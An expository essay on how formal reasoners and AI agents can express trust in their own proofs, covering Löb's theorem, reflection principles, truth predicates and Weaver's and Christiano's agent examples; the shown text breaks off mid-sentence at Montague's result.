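# Self-confidence in formal reasoners: why reasoning about one's own soundness leads to quantifying over theories

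## What does it mean for a formal reasoner to have confidence in itself?

A formal reasoner, such as a theorem-proving program, reaches each conclusion by proof from stated axioms. It has self-confidence if it accepts the claim that its own conclusions are true. Logicians have studied claims of this kind since the early 1930s, when Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Researchers who study artificial agents took up the subject later, because a program that acts on what it proves, and that may also build or rewrite other programs, seems to need some ground for relying on proofs it has not yet seen.

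*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the simplest agent of this sort. A machine M reasons inside a fixed theory and may perform a given action once it has proved a specific sentence, the licensing sentence. For example, it might open a valve once it has proved that the pressure will stay below a limit. Newer work, such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), often studies agents that maximise expected utility instead, but the difficulty is easiest to see in the machine that acts on proofs.

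### Theories, proofs and numbers

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, "add one", addition and multiplication, plus the induction axioms, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n+1 has it whenever n does. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so a program can check it. For example, if we write 0′ for 1 and 0′′ for 2, PA proves 1+1=2 using two axioms. One gives 0′+0′ = (0′+0)′ and the other gives 0′+0 = 0′, so the sum is 0′′.

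Proofs are strings of symbols and arithmetic is about numbers, so Gödel assigned a number to each string. The details of the coding hardly matter, provided that a program can convert strings to numbers and back. In a toy version, the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the symbol = gets 2, and these numbers become exponents on successive primes. The sentence 0=0 then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the sentence. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A, so in this coding ⌜0=0⌝ is 90. Proofs get codes in much the same way.

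Checking a proof thereby becomes a calculation on numbers, and arithmetic can express it. For a theory T there is a formula Prf_T(y, x) that holds exactly when y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x. The provability predicate of T is the formula

Prov_T(x): there is a number y such that Prf_T(y, x).

In the toy coding, Prov_PA(90) is a true claim about numbers, since PA proves 0=0. The exact form of the predicate matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes J. Barkley Rosser's variant, which applies to the same sentences as the standard predicate if the theory is consistent. A theory can prove its own "consistency" when it is expressed with Rosser's predicate, which is why the classical limits apply to the standard, direct predicate.

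Consistency is the property of proving no contradiction. In arithmetic one can express it as

Con(T): not Prov_T(⌜0=1⌝),

or in words, no number codes a proof of 0=1 in T. This is a Π1 sentence, meaning a sentence to the effect that every number passes some mechanical check. "This program never halts" has the same form (for every n, the program is still running after n steps), and so does Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Π1 sentence is false, some particular number fails the check, and a calculation will expose it.

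A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, where "true" means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is stronger than consistency. By Gödel's result, if PA is consistent, then it cannot prove Con(PA), so adding the denial of Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory U (for "unsound") is consistent, but it proves the false sentence that some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1.

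The last term to define is the truth predicate, a formula or added symbol that applies to exactly the codes of a language's true sentences. It should satisfy True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for each sentence A of that language, so that True(90) holds exactly when 0=0. Arithmetic can define a truth predicate for sentences without quantifiers such as "every" and "some", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains. Alfred Tarski proved that it cannot define one for the whole language of arithmetic, so a predicate for the whole language requires a new symbol and axioms for it.

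### Three strengths of reflection principle

Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, compares four ways to express that a theory is trustworthy. Con(T) is the weakest. The other three are reflection principles, which are statements or lists of statements to the effect that what a theory proves is true.

Local reflection is a list with one entry for each sentence A of the language:

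Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A

The entry for a sentence A is the statement "if T proves A, then A." The entry for 1+1=2 adds nothing to PA, which already proves 1+1=2. The entry for 0=1 adds a good deal. Because T can prove that 0=1 is false, the entry amounts to the claim that T does not prove 0=1, which is Con(T).

Uniform reflection has one entry for each formula A(x) with a number variable:

∀n ( Prov_T(⌜A(n̄)⌝) → A(n) )

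Here n̄ is the numeral for n, the symbol 0 followed by n strokes. Uniform reflection means that for every number n, if T proves that n has the property A, then n has it. For example, let A(n) be "program p halts on input n", and suppose an agent has shown that for every n, T proves A(n̄). Local reflection lets the agent conclude "p halts on input 0", "p halts on input 1", and so on for any particular input. But a proof can use only finitely many instances of local reflection, so the agent cannot in general use them to prove "p halts on every input", whereas a single instance of uniform reflection is enough.

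Global reflection is a single sentence:

∀x ( Prov_T(x) → True(x) )

Global reflection is the statement that every sentence T proves is true. According to *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017), Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy held in 1968 that this is the intended soundness claim for a theory. The paper adds that global reflection implies every instance of uniform reflection once the truth predicate meets minimal conditions. For a single sentence A, global reflection leads from Prov_T(⌜A⌝) to True(⌜A⌝), and the equivalence True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A then gives A. The instances of uniform reflection, however, do not in general imply global reflection. The truth predicate also needs its own axioms, because without them one could interpret "True" as applying to every number, and global reflection would hold trivially.

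### Why an agent would want it

To prove theorems faster, Weaver's machine M builds an assistant, M′, to search for proofs. M programs M′ to use M's own theory S and to send an alert when it has proved the licensing sentence A₀. When the alert arrives, M can conclude Prov_S(⌜A₀⌝) because it knows how M′ works. But M may act only on A₀, and to infer A₀ from Prov_S(⌜A₀⌝) it needs the entry Prov_S(⌜A₀⌝) → A₀ from the local reflection list, which it does not have. By Löb's theorem (1955), a consistent theory of this kind proves such an entry only when it already proves A₀. So M has to fetch the proof from M′ and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

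This alone is a mild inconvenience, since checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. But in Weaver's second case, M has no assistant and can't check the proof. It has a short proof that a proof of A₀ exists, but the proof of A₀ itself is far too long for M ever to write out. M is still not allowed to act, even though it has every reason to think A₀ is true.

An engineer would change the licence so that Prov_S(⌜A⌝) permits whatever A permits. Weaver grants that this resolves both cases, then describes two more that it does not resolve.

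- The licensing sentence is "for every n, A(n)", and M has proved that S proves each A(n). M then has neither the general sentence nor a proof that S proves the general sentence, so even the broadened licence does not apply.
- M has proved "A₀, or S proves A₀". Either half would license the action, but M may be unable to prove either half separately. Weaver credits this formulation to Cameron Freer.

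Weaver shows that no consistent theory S containing PA can avoid the first case. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in S". The following argument can be carried out inside S for any n. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(n). If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). S therefore proves that, for every n, S proves A(n). If S could always infer "for every n, A(n)" from such a result, it would prove Con(S), which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

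Crossing out the provability predicates in M's conclusions and acting on what remains is even worse. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0=1. Crossing out the provability predicates in this theorem leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is false.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at the same need by a different route in the post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. His agent has a complete description of its world, so every question it faces is mathematical, and it decides by consulting a deduction engine. The engine uses energy, so the agent needs a reason not to replace it with a device that issues pseudo-random verdicts. The natural reason is that the engine's verdicts are true while random ones often are not, but saying that the engine's verdicts are true amounts to claiming that the engine is sound.

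The discussion under the post gives an example with two boxes. The engine deduces that opening box B is fatal and that box A contains a nickel, so the agent opens A. Earlier, the agent might have asked whether to use the engine for such choices or just guess. To justify using the engine, the agent would need something like "if the engine concludes that A is better than B, then A is better than B". This is an instance of local reflection, and by Löb's theorem, an engine that proved it would also prove that A is better than B, whatever the boxes contained.

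A commenter objected that the agent needs no such premise. It can deduce that if it swapped the engine for a random device, its later choices would be random and rarely the best available, and so keep the engine. On this view, the agent trusts the engine by using it and doesn't need to state that trust. The commenter also complained, fairly, that the example lets the agent simply deduce consequences when it chooses a box, but requires it to establish the engine's usefulness first when it chooses between deducing and guessing. The objection seems right for any decision where the agent can carry out the deduction on the spot. It has less force for later decisions. Running the engine uses energy, so the agent has to expect that verdicts it has not yet computed will be good, not just show that random choices are bad. That expectation is a reflection principle restricted to sentences about boxes.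 Weaver's machine is in the same position with a proof it has not read.

### Knowing what one believes, and being consistent

For an agent reasoning in a theory T, self-confidence is the step from Prov_T(⌜A⌝) to A. Self-knowledge goes in the other direction and takes little extra work. Whenever T proves A, T also proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝), because T can carry out the calculation that checks the proof. The agent can therefore certify, for each theorem it has proved, that it has proved it. This already counts as reflective reasoning in the sense of LessWrong's *Reflective Reasoning*, "reasoning about one's own reasoning", but it doesn't show that the theorems are true, since Christiano's random device could keep an equally accurate log of its verdicts.

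A reasoner is either consistent or not, whatever it accepts about itself, and one that accepts its own consistency has accepted only part of its soundness. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection restricted to purely universal sentences, which are in essence the Π1 sentences. If T proves a false Π1 sentence, then some number is a counterexample, and T can prove this by computation, so T is inconsistent. An agent that accepts Con(T) may therefore rely on T's proofs that a program never halts.

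It has no such reason to trust its proofs that a program does halt. For example, one program searches through all PA-proofs and stops when it finds one of 0=1. U proves that this program halts, but an agent that reasoned in U and waited for the program to finish would wait forever, without having contradicted itself. U also proves its own inconsistency. It proves that a PA-proof of 0=1 exists, and any such proof is also a U-proof because U contains all of PA's axioms. Adding Con(U) or any of the reflection principles to U therefore produces a contradiction. So a consistent reasoner can become inconsistent by accepting that its conclusions are true.

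Even where that acceptance would be harmless, the agent may have no single sentence in which to express it. Local and uniform reflection are infinite lists of sentences, and no single entry states that the theory as a whole is sound. Christiano ran into the same problem when he tried using degrees of belief in place of proofs. His agent could believe, one statement at a time, that its probabilities matched the facts, but his description contained no explicit statement "X is well calibrated" for the agent X to reason about, and he asked whether there ought to be one. For theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Tarski's theorem rules out the obvious single sentence. A theory cannot state its whole soundness in its own language because that language has no suitable truth predicate. What must an agent's language contain for the agent to state its confidence in itself?

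## Why can a reasoner not simply assume that whatever it proves is true?

Each instance of local reflection, Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A, is a sentence of arithmetic, so a reasoner can state it in the language it already uses. The reasoner already relies on its own proofs, but it can't consistently adopt all of these sentences as axioms if T is the theory that includes them. By Löb's theorem, that theory would prove every sentence, including false ones.

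### Three conditions and a lemma

Logicians shorten Prov_T(⌜A⌝) to □A. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, which hold for PA and for stronger theories:

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A.

P1 is the self-knowledge that comes from checking one's own proofs. P2 holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. P3 is P1 stated inside T. The idea is no harder, but according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, working it out for PA takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail.

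Predicates other than provability can also satisfy these three conditions. One exercise in the textbook is to show that the formula "x codes a sentence" does. Löb's theorem applies to any predicate that satisfies them, including one for what an agent believes, however the agent came by its beliefs.

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a mechanical way to construct a sentence D such that T proves

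D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The construction diagonalises a formula, which means replacing its variable with the numeral for the formula's own code. Arithmetic can express this because it is a computation on codes. Let G(x) be the formula "diagonalising the formula with code x gives a sentence with property F", and let D be the result of diagonalising G. Then D amounts to the claim that the result of diagonalising G, which is D itself, has property F.

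The lemma guarantees only that T proves that D and F(⌜D⌝) are equivalent, which is all Löb's proof needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it suggests too much to describe D, as people often do, as a sentence that says of itself that it has property F, because the lemma does not guarantee that D and F(⌜D⌝) have the same meaning.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's original proof used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite case, a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Löb's answer covered far more than H:

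If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Since T proves □H → H, it follows that T proves H.

To prove the theorem, we apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then A". This gives a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then A". If T proves □A → A, then T proves each of the following lines.

1. C ↔ (□C → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. C → (□C → A), from line 1.
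3. □(C → (□C → A)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □C → □(□C → A), from line 3 by P2.
5. □C → (□□C → □A), from line 4 by P2.
6. □C → □□C, by P3.
7. □C → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, by assumption.
9. □C → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. C, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □C, from line 10 by P1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence A. The assumption enters only at line 8, and four lines later T has proved A.

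*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, known to logicians as Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The proof has no direct counterpart in arithmetic, which cannot express "true" for its whole language, but arithmetic can express "provable", and the assumption □A → A supplies the step from provable to true that the argument needs.

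### How the assumption produces a false belief

The machine M may open a valve once it has proved A, the statement that the pressure will stay below a limit. Suppose that A is false and that M's theory contains no information about the pressure. M's designer now adds the axiom "if M proves A, then A", where "proves" means "proves from M's axioms, including this one".

The axiom looks cautious, because it doesn't state that the pressure will stay low, only that M will not be wrong if it ever reaches that conclusion. But M can now run Löb's proof, with C equivalent to "if M proves C, the pressure will stay low":

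- Suppose M proves C. Then M also proves the equivalent conditional, "if M proves C, the pressure will stay low".
- M can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves C.
- Putting these together, M proves that the pressure will stay low. By the new axiom, the pressure will stay low.
- This shows that if M proves C, the pressure will stay low. That conditional is equivalent to C, so M has now proved C.
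- M checks that it has proved C, concludes that the pressure will stay low, and opens the valve.

None of these steps used a measurement. If the designer had instead added the corresponding axiom for "the pressure will exceed the limit", M would have proved that sentence. The full local reflection list contains both axioms, so a machine that adopted the list would prove both sentences. Because they contradict each other, it could then prove anything.

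M's past reliability does not justify adopting the axiom "if M proves A, then A". The axiom was true before M adopted it, but only because M could not prove A. Adopting the axiom lets M prove A, and since A is false, this makes the axiom false.

### Consistency as a special case

When A is 0=1, the local reflection instance □A → A is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove 0=1 by Löb's theorem. So a consistent theory that satisfies the three provability conditions cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

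It also explains why Rosser's variant of the provability predicate behaves differently. A consistent theory can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense, so Rosser's predicate, which satisfies P1, must violate P2 or P3. An agent that used it could prove a theorem that looks like self-confidence, but could no longer reason normally about what follows from its own proofs.

Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* argues that the result matters because of what it means for David Hilbert's program. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, inside a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency,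 and a weaker theory cannot prove it either, because ZFC proves everything the weaker theory does. This also rules out a natural design for an agent, in which a small, well-understood core certifies the large theory that the agent uses for everything else, whenever the core's theory is part of the larger one.

### Trusting a theory from outside it

A reasoner can still trust T if it reasons in a theory other than T. Let T⁺ be T plus the axiom Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A for every sentence A. The subscript T indicates that these axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T⁺.

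If T is sound, so is T⁺, because every new axiom Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A is true. If T does not prove A, the axiom is true because its antecedent is false. If T does prove A, then A is true because T is sound, which makes the axiom true. T⁺ also proves Con(T), which T cannot prove. But Löb's theorem still applies to T⁺, so T⁺ cannot prove Prov_{T⁺}(⌜A⌝) → A unless it already proves A.

Suppose M reasons in T⁺ and has an assistant that searches for proofs in T. When the assistant reports a proof of the licensing sentence, M can act without reading the proof. M can't do this if the assistant searches for proofs in T⁺. M's designer could add reflection for T⁺ as well, and then for the theory that results, but no theory in the series includes reflection for itself.

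Gödel drew a related conclusion in a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Anyone who claims to see with certainty that all the axioms on a definite list are correct, and that the list contains all of mathematics, contradicts themselves. Whoever sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms. Likewise, an artificial reasoner that accepts that T is sound accepts more than T proves, so T no longer fully describes how it reasons.

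### A rule is weaker than an axiom

A weaker alternative to the axiom is a rule that lets M conclude A once it has proved □A. The rule is harmless in a sound theory T. If T proves □A, then □A is true, so T can prove A without the rule.

M can apply the rule only to a conclusion it has already established, but it can use the implication □A → A under a supposition, in the middle of an argument. Löb's proof uses the implication this way. Line 7 is □C → □A, where □A holds only on the supposition □C. T needs the implication to get from there to □C → A at line 9. With only the rule, the proof stops at line 7, because T has not proved □A.

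The rule would also give the implication if T were complete, meaning that it proved or refuted every sentence. For each A, T would then prove either □A or its negation. If it proved □A, the rule would give A, and □A → A would follow. If it refuted □A, then □A → A would follow because its first half is false. T would therefore prove the entire local reflection list, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So a consistent T that obeys the rule must leave some sentences □A undecided, and in those cases the rule does not give the implication.

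The rule can still make a consistent but unsound theory inconsistent. One example is U, the theory obtained by adding the denial of Con(PA) to PA. U proves that U proves 0=1, so with the rule it would also prove 0=1.

A sound theory T also can't prove in general that it obeys the rule. For the sentence 0=1, it would have to prove □□(0=1) → □(0=1), which has the form □B → B with □(0=1) in place of B. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □(0=1), the false statement that T is inconsistent. M can therefore follow the rule safely without being able to prove that doing so is safe.

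### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan retold these results as puzzles about people with beliefs. In *Forever Undecided*, a visitor comes to an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells the visitor, "You will never know that I'm a knight." If the native were a knave, this would be false, and the visitor would come to know that a knave is a knight, which is impossible. So the native is a knight. But a visitor who follows this argument then knows that the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false, even though knights always tell the truth.

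Smullyan replies that there is no paradox until we specify the visitor's reasoning abilities. If the visitor walks away and never thinks about the remark again, the native told the truth. Smullyan therefore grades reasoners by ability. A reasoner of type 4 believes everything that follows logically from their beliefs, and believes that their beliefs are closed under logical inference. Whenever they believe p, they also believe that they believe p, and they believe that this is true of them. These abilities match the three provability conditions, with "believes" in place of "proves".

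The island can replace the diagonal lemma. Suppose a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, it will rain tomorrow." The visitor can work out that the native is a knight if and only if that conditional is true, so "the native is a knight" serves as C. Suppose the visitor is of type 4 and also believes, "If I come to believe that it will rain tomorrow, then it will." By Löb's argument, the visitor will then believe that it will rain tomorrow, without any evidence about the weather. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if they believe "if I believe p, then p" only when they already believe p. Every type 4 reasoner with access to such self-referential sentences is modest.

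*Forever Undecided* defines a reasoner as stable if, for every p, they believe p whenever they believe that they believe p. This is the rule that infers A from □A, with □ read as belief. Suppose that a type 4 reasoner with access to the self-referential sentences Löb's theorem requires believes that they are stable. Then for any p, however absurd, they believe "if I believe that I believe p, then I believe p". By Löb's theorem, they come to believe "I believe p". If they really are stable, they then believe p, and so they believe everything. If they are consistent, they must hold false beliefs about what they believe, and so they are not stable.

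### Logics of knowledge and belief

Smullyan's parallel causes trouble for the modal logics that philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists use to describe rational agents. These logics have an operator K for "the agent knows that" or B for "the agent believes that". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examined what happens when the agent can also form self-referential sentences such as C. All the usual systems have the counterparts of P1 and P2. Löb's theorem follows if the logic also has the counterpart of P3, known in this field as positive introspection, which says that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

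| Logic | What it describes | Source of positive introspection | Result with self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Follows from the truth axiom and negative introspection | The agent knows every sentence |
| S4, in Jaakko Hintikka's version | Knowledge | An axiom | The agent knows every sentence |
| KD45 | Belief | An axiom | The agent believes a contradiction, against an axiom |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | Both | Follows from other axioms | Both operators collapse |

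Negative introspection means that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. The truth axiom, Kφ → φ, means that whatever the agent knows is true. For knowledge, this axiom is the same as the local reflection list, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove every sentence. KD45 has no truth axiom for belief, but it does have an axiom that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. The agent therefore believes that it is consistent, and by the argument for Gödel's second theorem, its beliefs are inconsistent.

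All of this depends on allowing self-referential sentences. In their usual form, the four logics have no means of constructing C, and they are consistent. Ahrenbach argues that people plainly can reason about such sentences, that advanced artificial agents will too, and that game theory already uses them to define common knowledge, as in "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". The argument from game theory is weak because Löb's proof depends on the self-reference in C being in the "if" part of a conditional. The definition of common knowledge has no self-reference in that position, and logics that include the definition have ordinary models with no contradiction.

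The first argument is stronger. *Languages with Self Reference II* supports it, saying that modal operators lose their apparent advantages over predicates on codes once a language allows self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy views the parallel differently. It says that comparing the strength of knowledge and formal provability, or combining them in one system, seems misguided because only knowledge has a truth axiom.

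Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics. Both keep the truth axiom for knowledge and consistency for belief, but give up positive introspection. They also omit negative introspection, because it would bring positive introspection back. Each instead has a weaker connection between belief and knowledge. In one, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ; in the other, only if it does not know that it fails to know φ. As a result, the agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Ahrenbach considers this realistic for human-like agents, and it probably is. But a theorem-proving machine does not have this option. In any theory that contains PA, with the standard provability predicate, P3 is a theorem, so the designer cannot withdraw it.

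The replacement logics also become inconsistent if they admit a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D". Suppose the agent knows D. By the truth axiom, D is true, so the agent does not know D, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore does not know D. That is equivalent to D, so we have proved D. Both logics keep the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument, a form of the paradox of the knower, does not use positive introspection, so giving up positive introspection blocks Löb's proof but not this one. A logic that admits D must also give up either the truth axiom or the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach considers dropping the truth axiom and decides against it, because an agent could then know something false.

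### Theories too weak for the argument

Another approach is to give the reasoner less arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard proofs of Gödel's second theorem need at least roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which has the defining equations for a large class of basic computations but much less induction than PA. The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories with less arithmetic than this that prove their own consistency, known as self-verifying theories.

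Willard's theories take subtraction and division as their basic operations. Addition and multiplication appear only as relations between three numbers, so that "x times y is z" means roughly that z divided by y is x. The theories can check whether the relation holds for three particular numbers, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The earlier versions also could not prove that every two numbers have a sum.

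This matters because a theory refers to its own sentences through their codes, and codes grow quickly when strings combine. Suppose we code strings as ordinary decimal numbers. Joining 1234 and 5678 gives 12345678, which is about the same size as their product, 7006652. So a theory that can't prove that products always exist has no general guarantee that it can join two strings or substitute a numeral into a formula, as diagonalising requires. Someone reasoning in ordinary arithmetic can still construct sentences like C for the weak theory, but the theory can't reproduce the diagonal argument about its own proofs, so Löb's proof can't reach line 7.

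Willard could then add the theory's consistency as an axiom without causing a contradiction. He proved that the new theory is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. One can even add any true Π1 sentence, such as Con(PA), and the theory remains consistent.

An agent that used such a theory couldn't rely on the general fact that any two numbers have a product, which makes even simple physics awkward. The theory proves only its own consistency, not its soundness, so the agent would still have no general justification for acting on proofs it has not read. The proof of consistency also just cites the axiom that asserts it. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's argument in ordinary arithmetic, so the agent's confidence in its theory would still depend on a stronger theory than the one it reasons in.

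## How can a reasoner say "everything I prove is true" in one sentence?

An agent that accepts every entry on the local reflection list can use any of them, but it has no belief about the list as a whole. It can't suppose that the whole list holds, deny that it does, or ask what would follow if it did, because each of these requires one sentence that expresses the whole list.

### What the machine cannot conclude

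In one of Weaver's cases, the machine M has proved that for every n, S proves A(n̄), but it can't conclude that every n has the property A. To draw this kind of conclusion in every case, M would have to prove Con(S), so more computing power would not help.

PA has the same gap with respect to its own axioms. For any particular k, PA proves that its first k axioms are consistent. These proofs follow a common pattern, and PA can prove that the pattern works for every k. So PA proves "for every k, PA proves that the first k axioms are consistent", but not "for every k, the first k axioms are consistent". Any proof of 0=1 would use only finitely many axioms, so the second sentence implies Con(PA).

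In the second case, M has proved "A₀, or S proves A₀". Con(S) is again an example. S proves "Con(S), or S proves Con(S)", because if S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(S). But if S is sound, it proves neither half. By Gödel's theorem it can't prove Con(S), and it can't prove that it proves Con(S) because that is false.

M is meant to argue as follows: either A₀ is true or S proves A₀; whatever S proves is true; so A₀ is true in both cases. For this one sentence, the local reflection entry for A₀ would be enough. But to use the argument for any licensing sentence, including ones it has not yet encountered, a machine needs the general premise "whatever S proves is true".

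### Why the general premise needs a truth predicate

The premise can't be written as ∀x ( Prov_S(x) → x ), because x stands for a number, the code of a sentence, and what follows the arrow must be a formula. A truth predicate solves this by turning the code back into a claim.

Bolander (2003) explains in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* that modal logics of knowledge have the same limitation. The operator K attaches to a sentence, so an agent can express "I know that the black block is on the floor". But Kx, where x is a variable, is not a formula, so the agent can't express "some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do". Bolander therefore treats knowledge as a predicate that applies to codes of sentences.

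One can also design a language whose variables range over its own expressions. Patrakeev (2024), in *A Self-Reflecting Formal Language*, constructs one called reflectica. It can express, without coding, that every formula is equivalent to the claim that its value is "true". However, some of its formulas have no value.

Whichever device the agent uses, its general statement will apply to itself. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, points out that this happens whenever a language can refer to all its own sentences and generalise about them. The agent might prove "Everything I prove is true", and that sentence would then guarantee its own truth.

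### Tarski's theorem

Suppose a theory T contains a modest amount of arithmetic and has a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A of its own language, T proves

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence L, known as the liar, for which T proves

L ↔ not True(⌜L⌝).

Substituting L for A in the first equivalence gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Combining this with the second equivalence gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ not True(⌜L⌝), a contradiction. So no consistent theory of this kind has such a formula.

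The argument also shows that truth in arithmetic is undefinable. If some arithmetical formula applied to exactly the codes of the true sentences, then both equivalences would hold for the ordinary numbers, which is impossible. But an arithmetical formula can define provability in T, so the theorems of T can't be exactly the true sentences. A sound theory of arithmetic therefore fails to prove some truths.

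### Truth up to a fixed complexity

Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one that begins with alternating quantifiers ("there is an x such that for every y there is a z...") and ends with a condition that a program can check. A level n sentence is one of this form with n quantifiers, starting with "there is". For each n ≥ 1, there is a formula True_n(x) such that PA proves True_n(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every level n sentence A. For example, True_2(x) amounts to "there is a number a such that for every number b, the check coded in x succeeds on a and b". A single formula works for all level 2 sentences because arithmetic can describe how any program runs.

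True_n is itself a level n formula, so its negation begins with "for every". The liar sentence L for True_n therefore lies outside level n. PA does not have to prove True_n(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so there is no contradiction.

An agent can now express its confidence one level at a time:

∀x ( if x codes a level n sentence and Prov_T(x), then True_n(x) )

This may be all M needs. If each of its licensing sentences has the form "at every moment, the pressure is below the limit", one low level covers them all. But T can't prove the statement for any level, because every level contains a sentence equivalent to 0=1, so each statement implies Con(T). Covering all of an agent's theorems would also require a statement for every level, which is again an infinite list.

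### Adding truth to arithmetic

Another option is to add True to PA as a new symbol, with axioms for its use. Suppose we add only the axioms True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, one for each arithmetical sentence A. A proof uses finitely many of these axioms, and one partial truth predicate covers all the sentences they mention. We can therefore replace True with that predicate throughout the proof and get a proof in PA. So the new axioms let us prove no new sentences of arithmetic. In particular, they do not let us prove that all of PA's theorems are true, since this would imply Con(PA).

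Compositional axioms are stronger because each is a generalisation about all arithmetical sentences:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
- "For every n, A(n)" is true if and only if A(n̄) is true for every number n.

If we also allow the word "true" in induction axioms, the enlarged theory, usually called CT, proves that PA is sound. It first proves that every axiom of PA is true and that the rules of logic lead only from true sentences to true sentences. Induction on the length of a proof then shows that every theorem of PA is true.

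The first step is the hardest, because PA has infinitely many induction axioms and CT must prove them all true in one argument. It does this by applying induction to the property "A(n̄) is true", where A is a variable ranging over formulas. This requires induction axioms that contain the word "true". Without those axioms, the compositional axioms would also prove no new sentences of arithmetic.

CT therefore proves global reflection for PA, the single sentence ∀x ( Prov_PA(x) → True(x) ). But it does not prove the same thing about itself, because its truth axioms cover only sentences of arithmetic, while many of CT's theorems contain the word "true". As Weaver describes, M may prove that it can prove A₀, but the proof it expects to find might use the truth predicate, and M has shown only that proofs without the truth predicate are reliable. Adding a second truth predicate for the language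 of CT would lead to the same problem for the resulting theory.

### A truth predicate that applies to itself

One could instead let a single truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it, and weaken Tarski's equivalence to avoid the liar. In *Languages with Self Reference II*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis uses a rule of this kind, based on work by Gilmore and Saul Kripke:

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A*

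Here A* is roughly the result of replacing each "not True(⌜B⌝)" in A with "True(⌜not B⌝)". If A does not contain "True", A* is just A. For a liar sentence L of the form "not True(l)", where l is a name for L, the rule gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ True(⌜not L⌝). This is odd, since we expect exactly one of L and not L to be true, but it is not a contradiction.

An agent with this predicate can express "everything I prove is true" in one sentence that covers its whole language, but it still can't prove that sentence. The rule leaves True(⌜0=1⌝) ↔ 0=1 unchanged, so a proof that everything the agent proves is true would also prove the agent's own consistency. Weaver makes the same point about Kripke's approach. Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory whatever truth predicate we add, so none lets the agent infer A from "I can prove A" for every A.

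### Knowledge in place of truth

The agent might avoid truth altogether and use "I know x", written K(x). Since only truths can be known, "whatever I prove, I know" would express the same confidence. But in 1963, Richard Montague showed that ordinary assumptions about such a predicate are contradictory. In Bolander's version, there are four of them:

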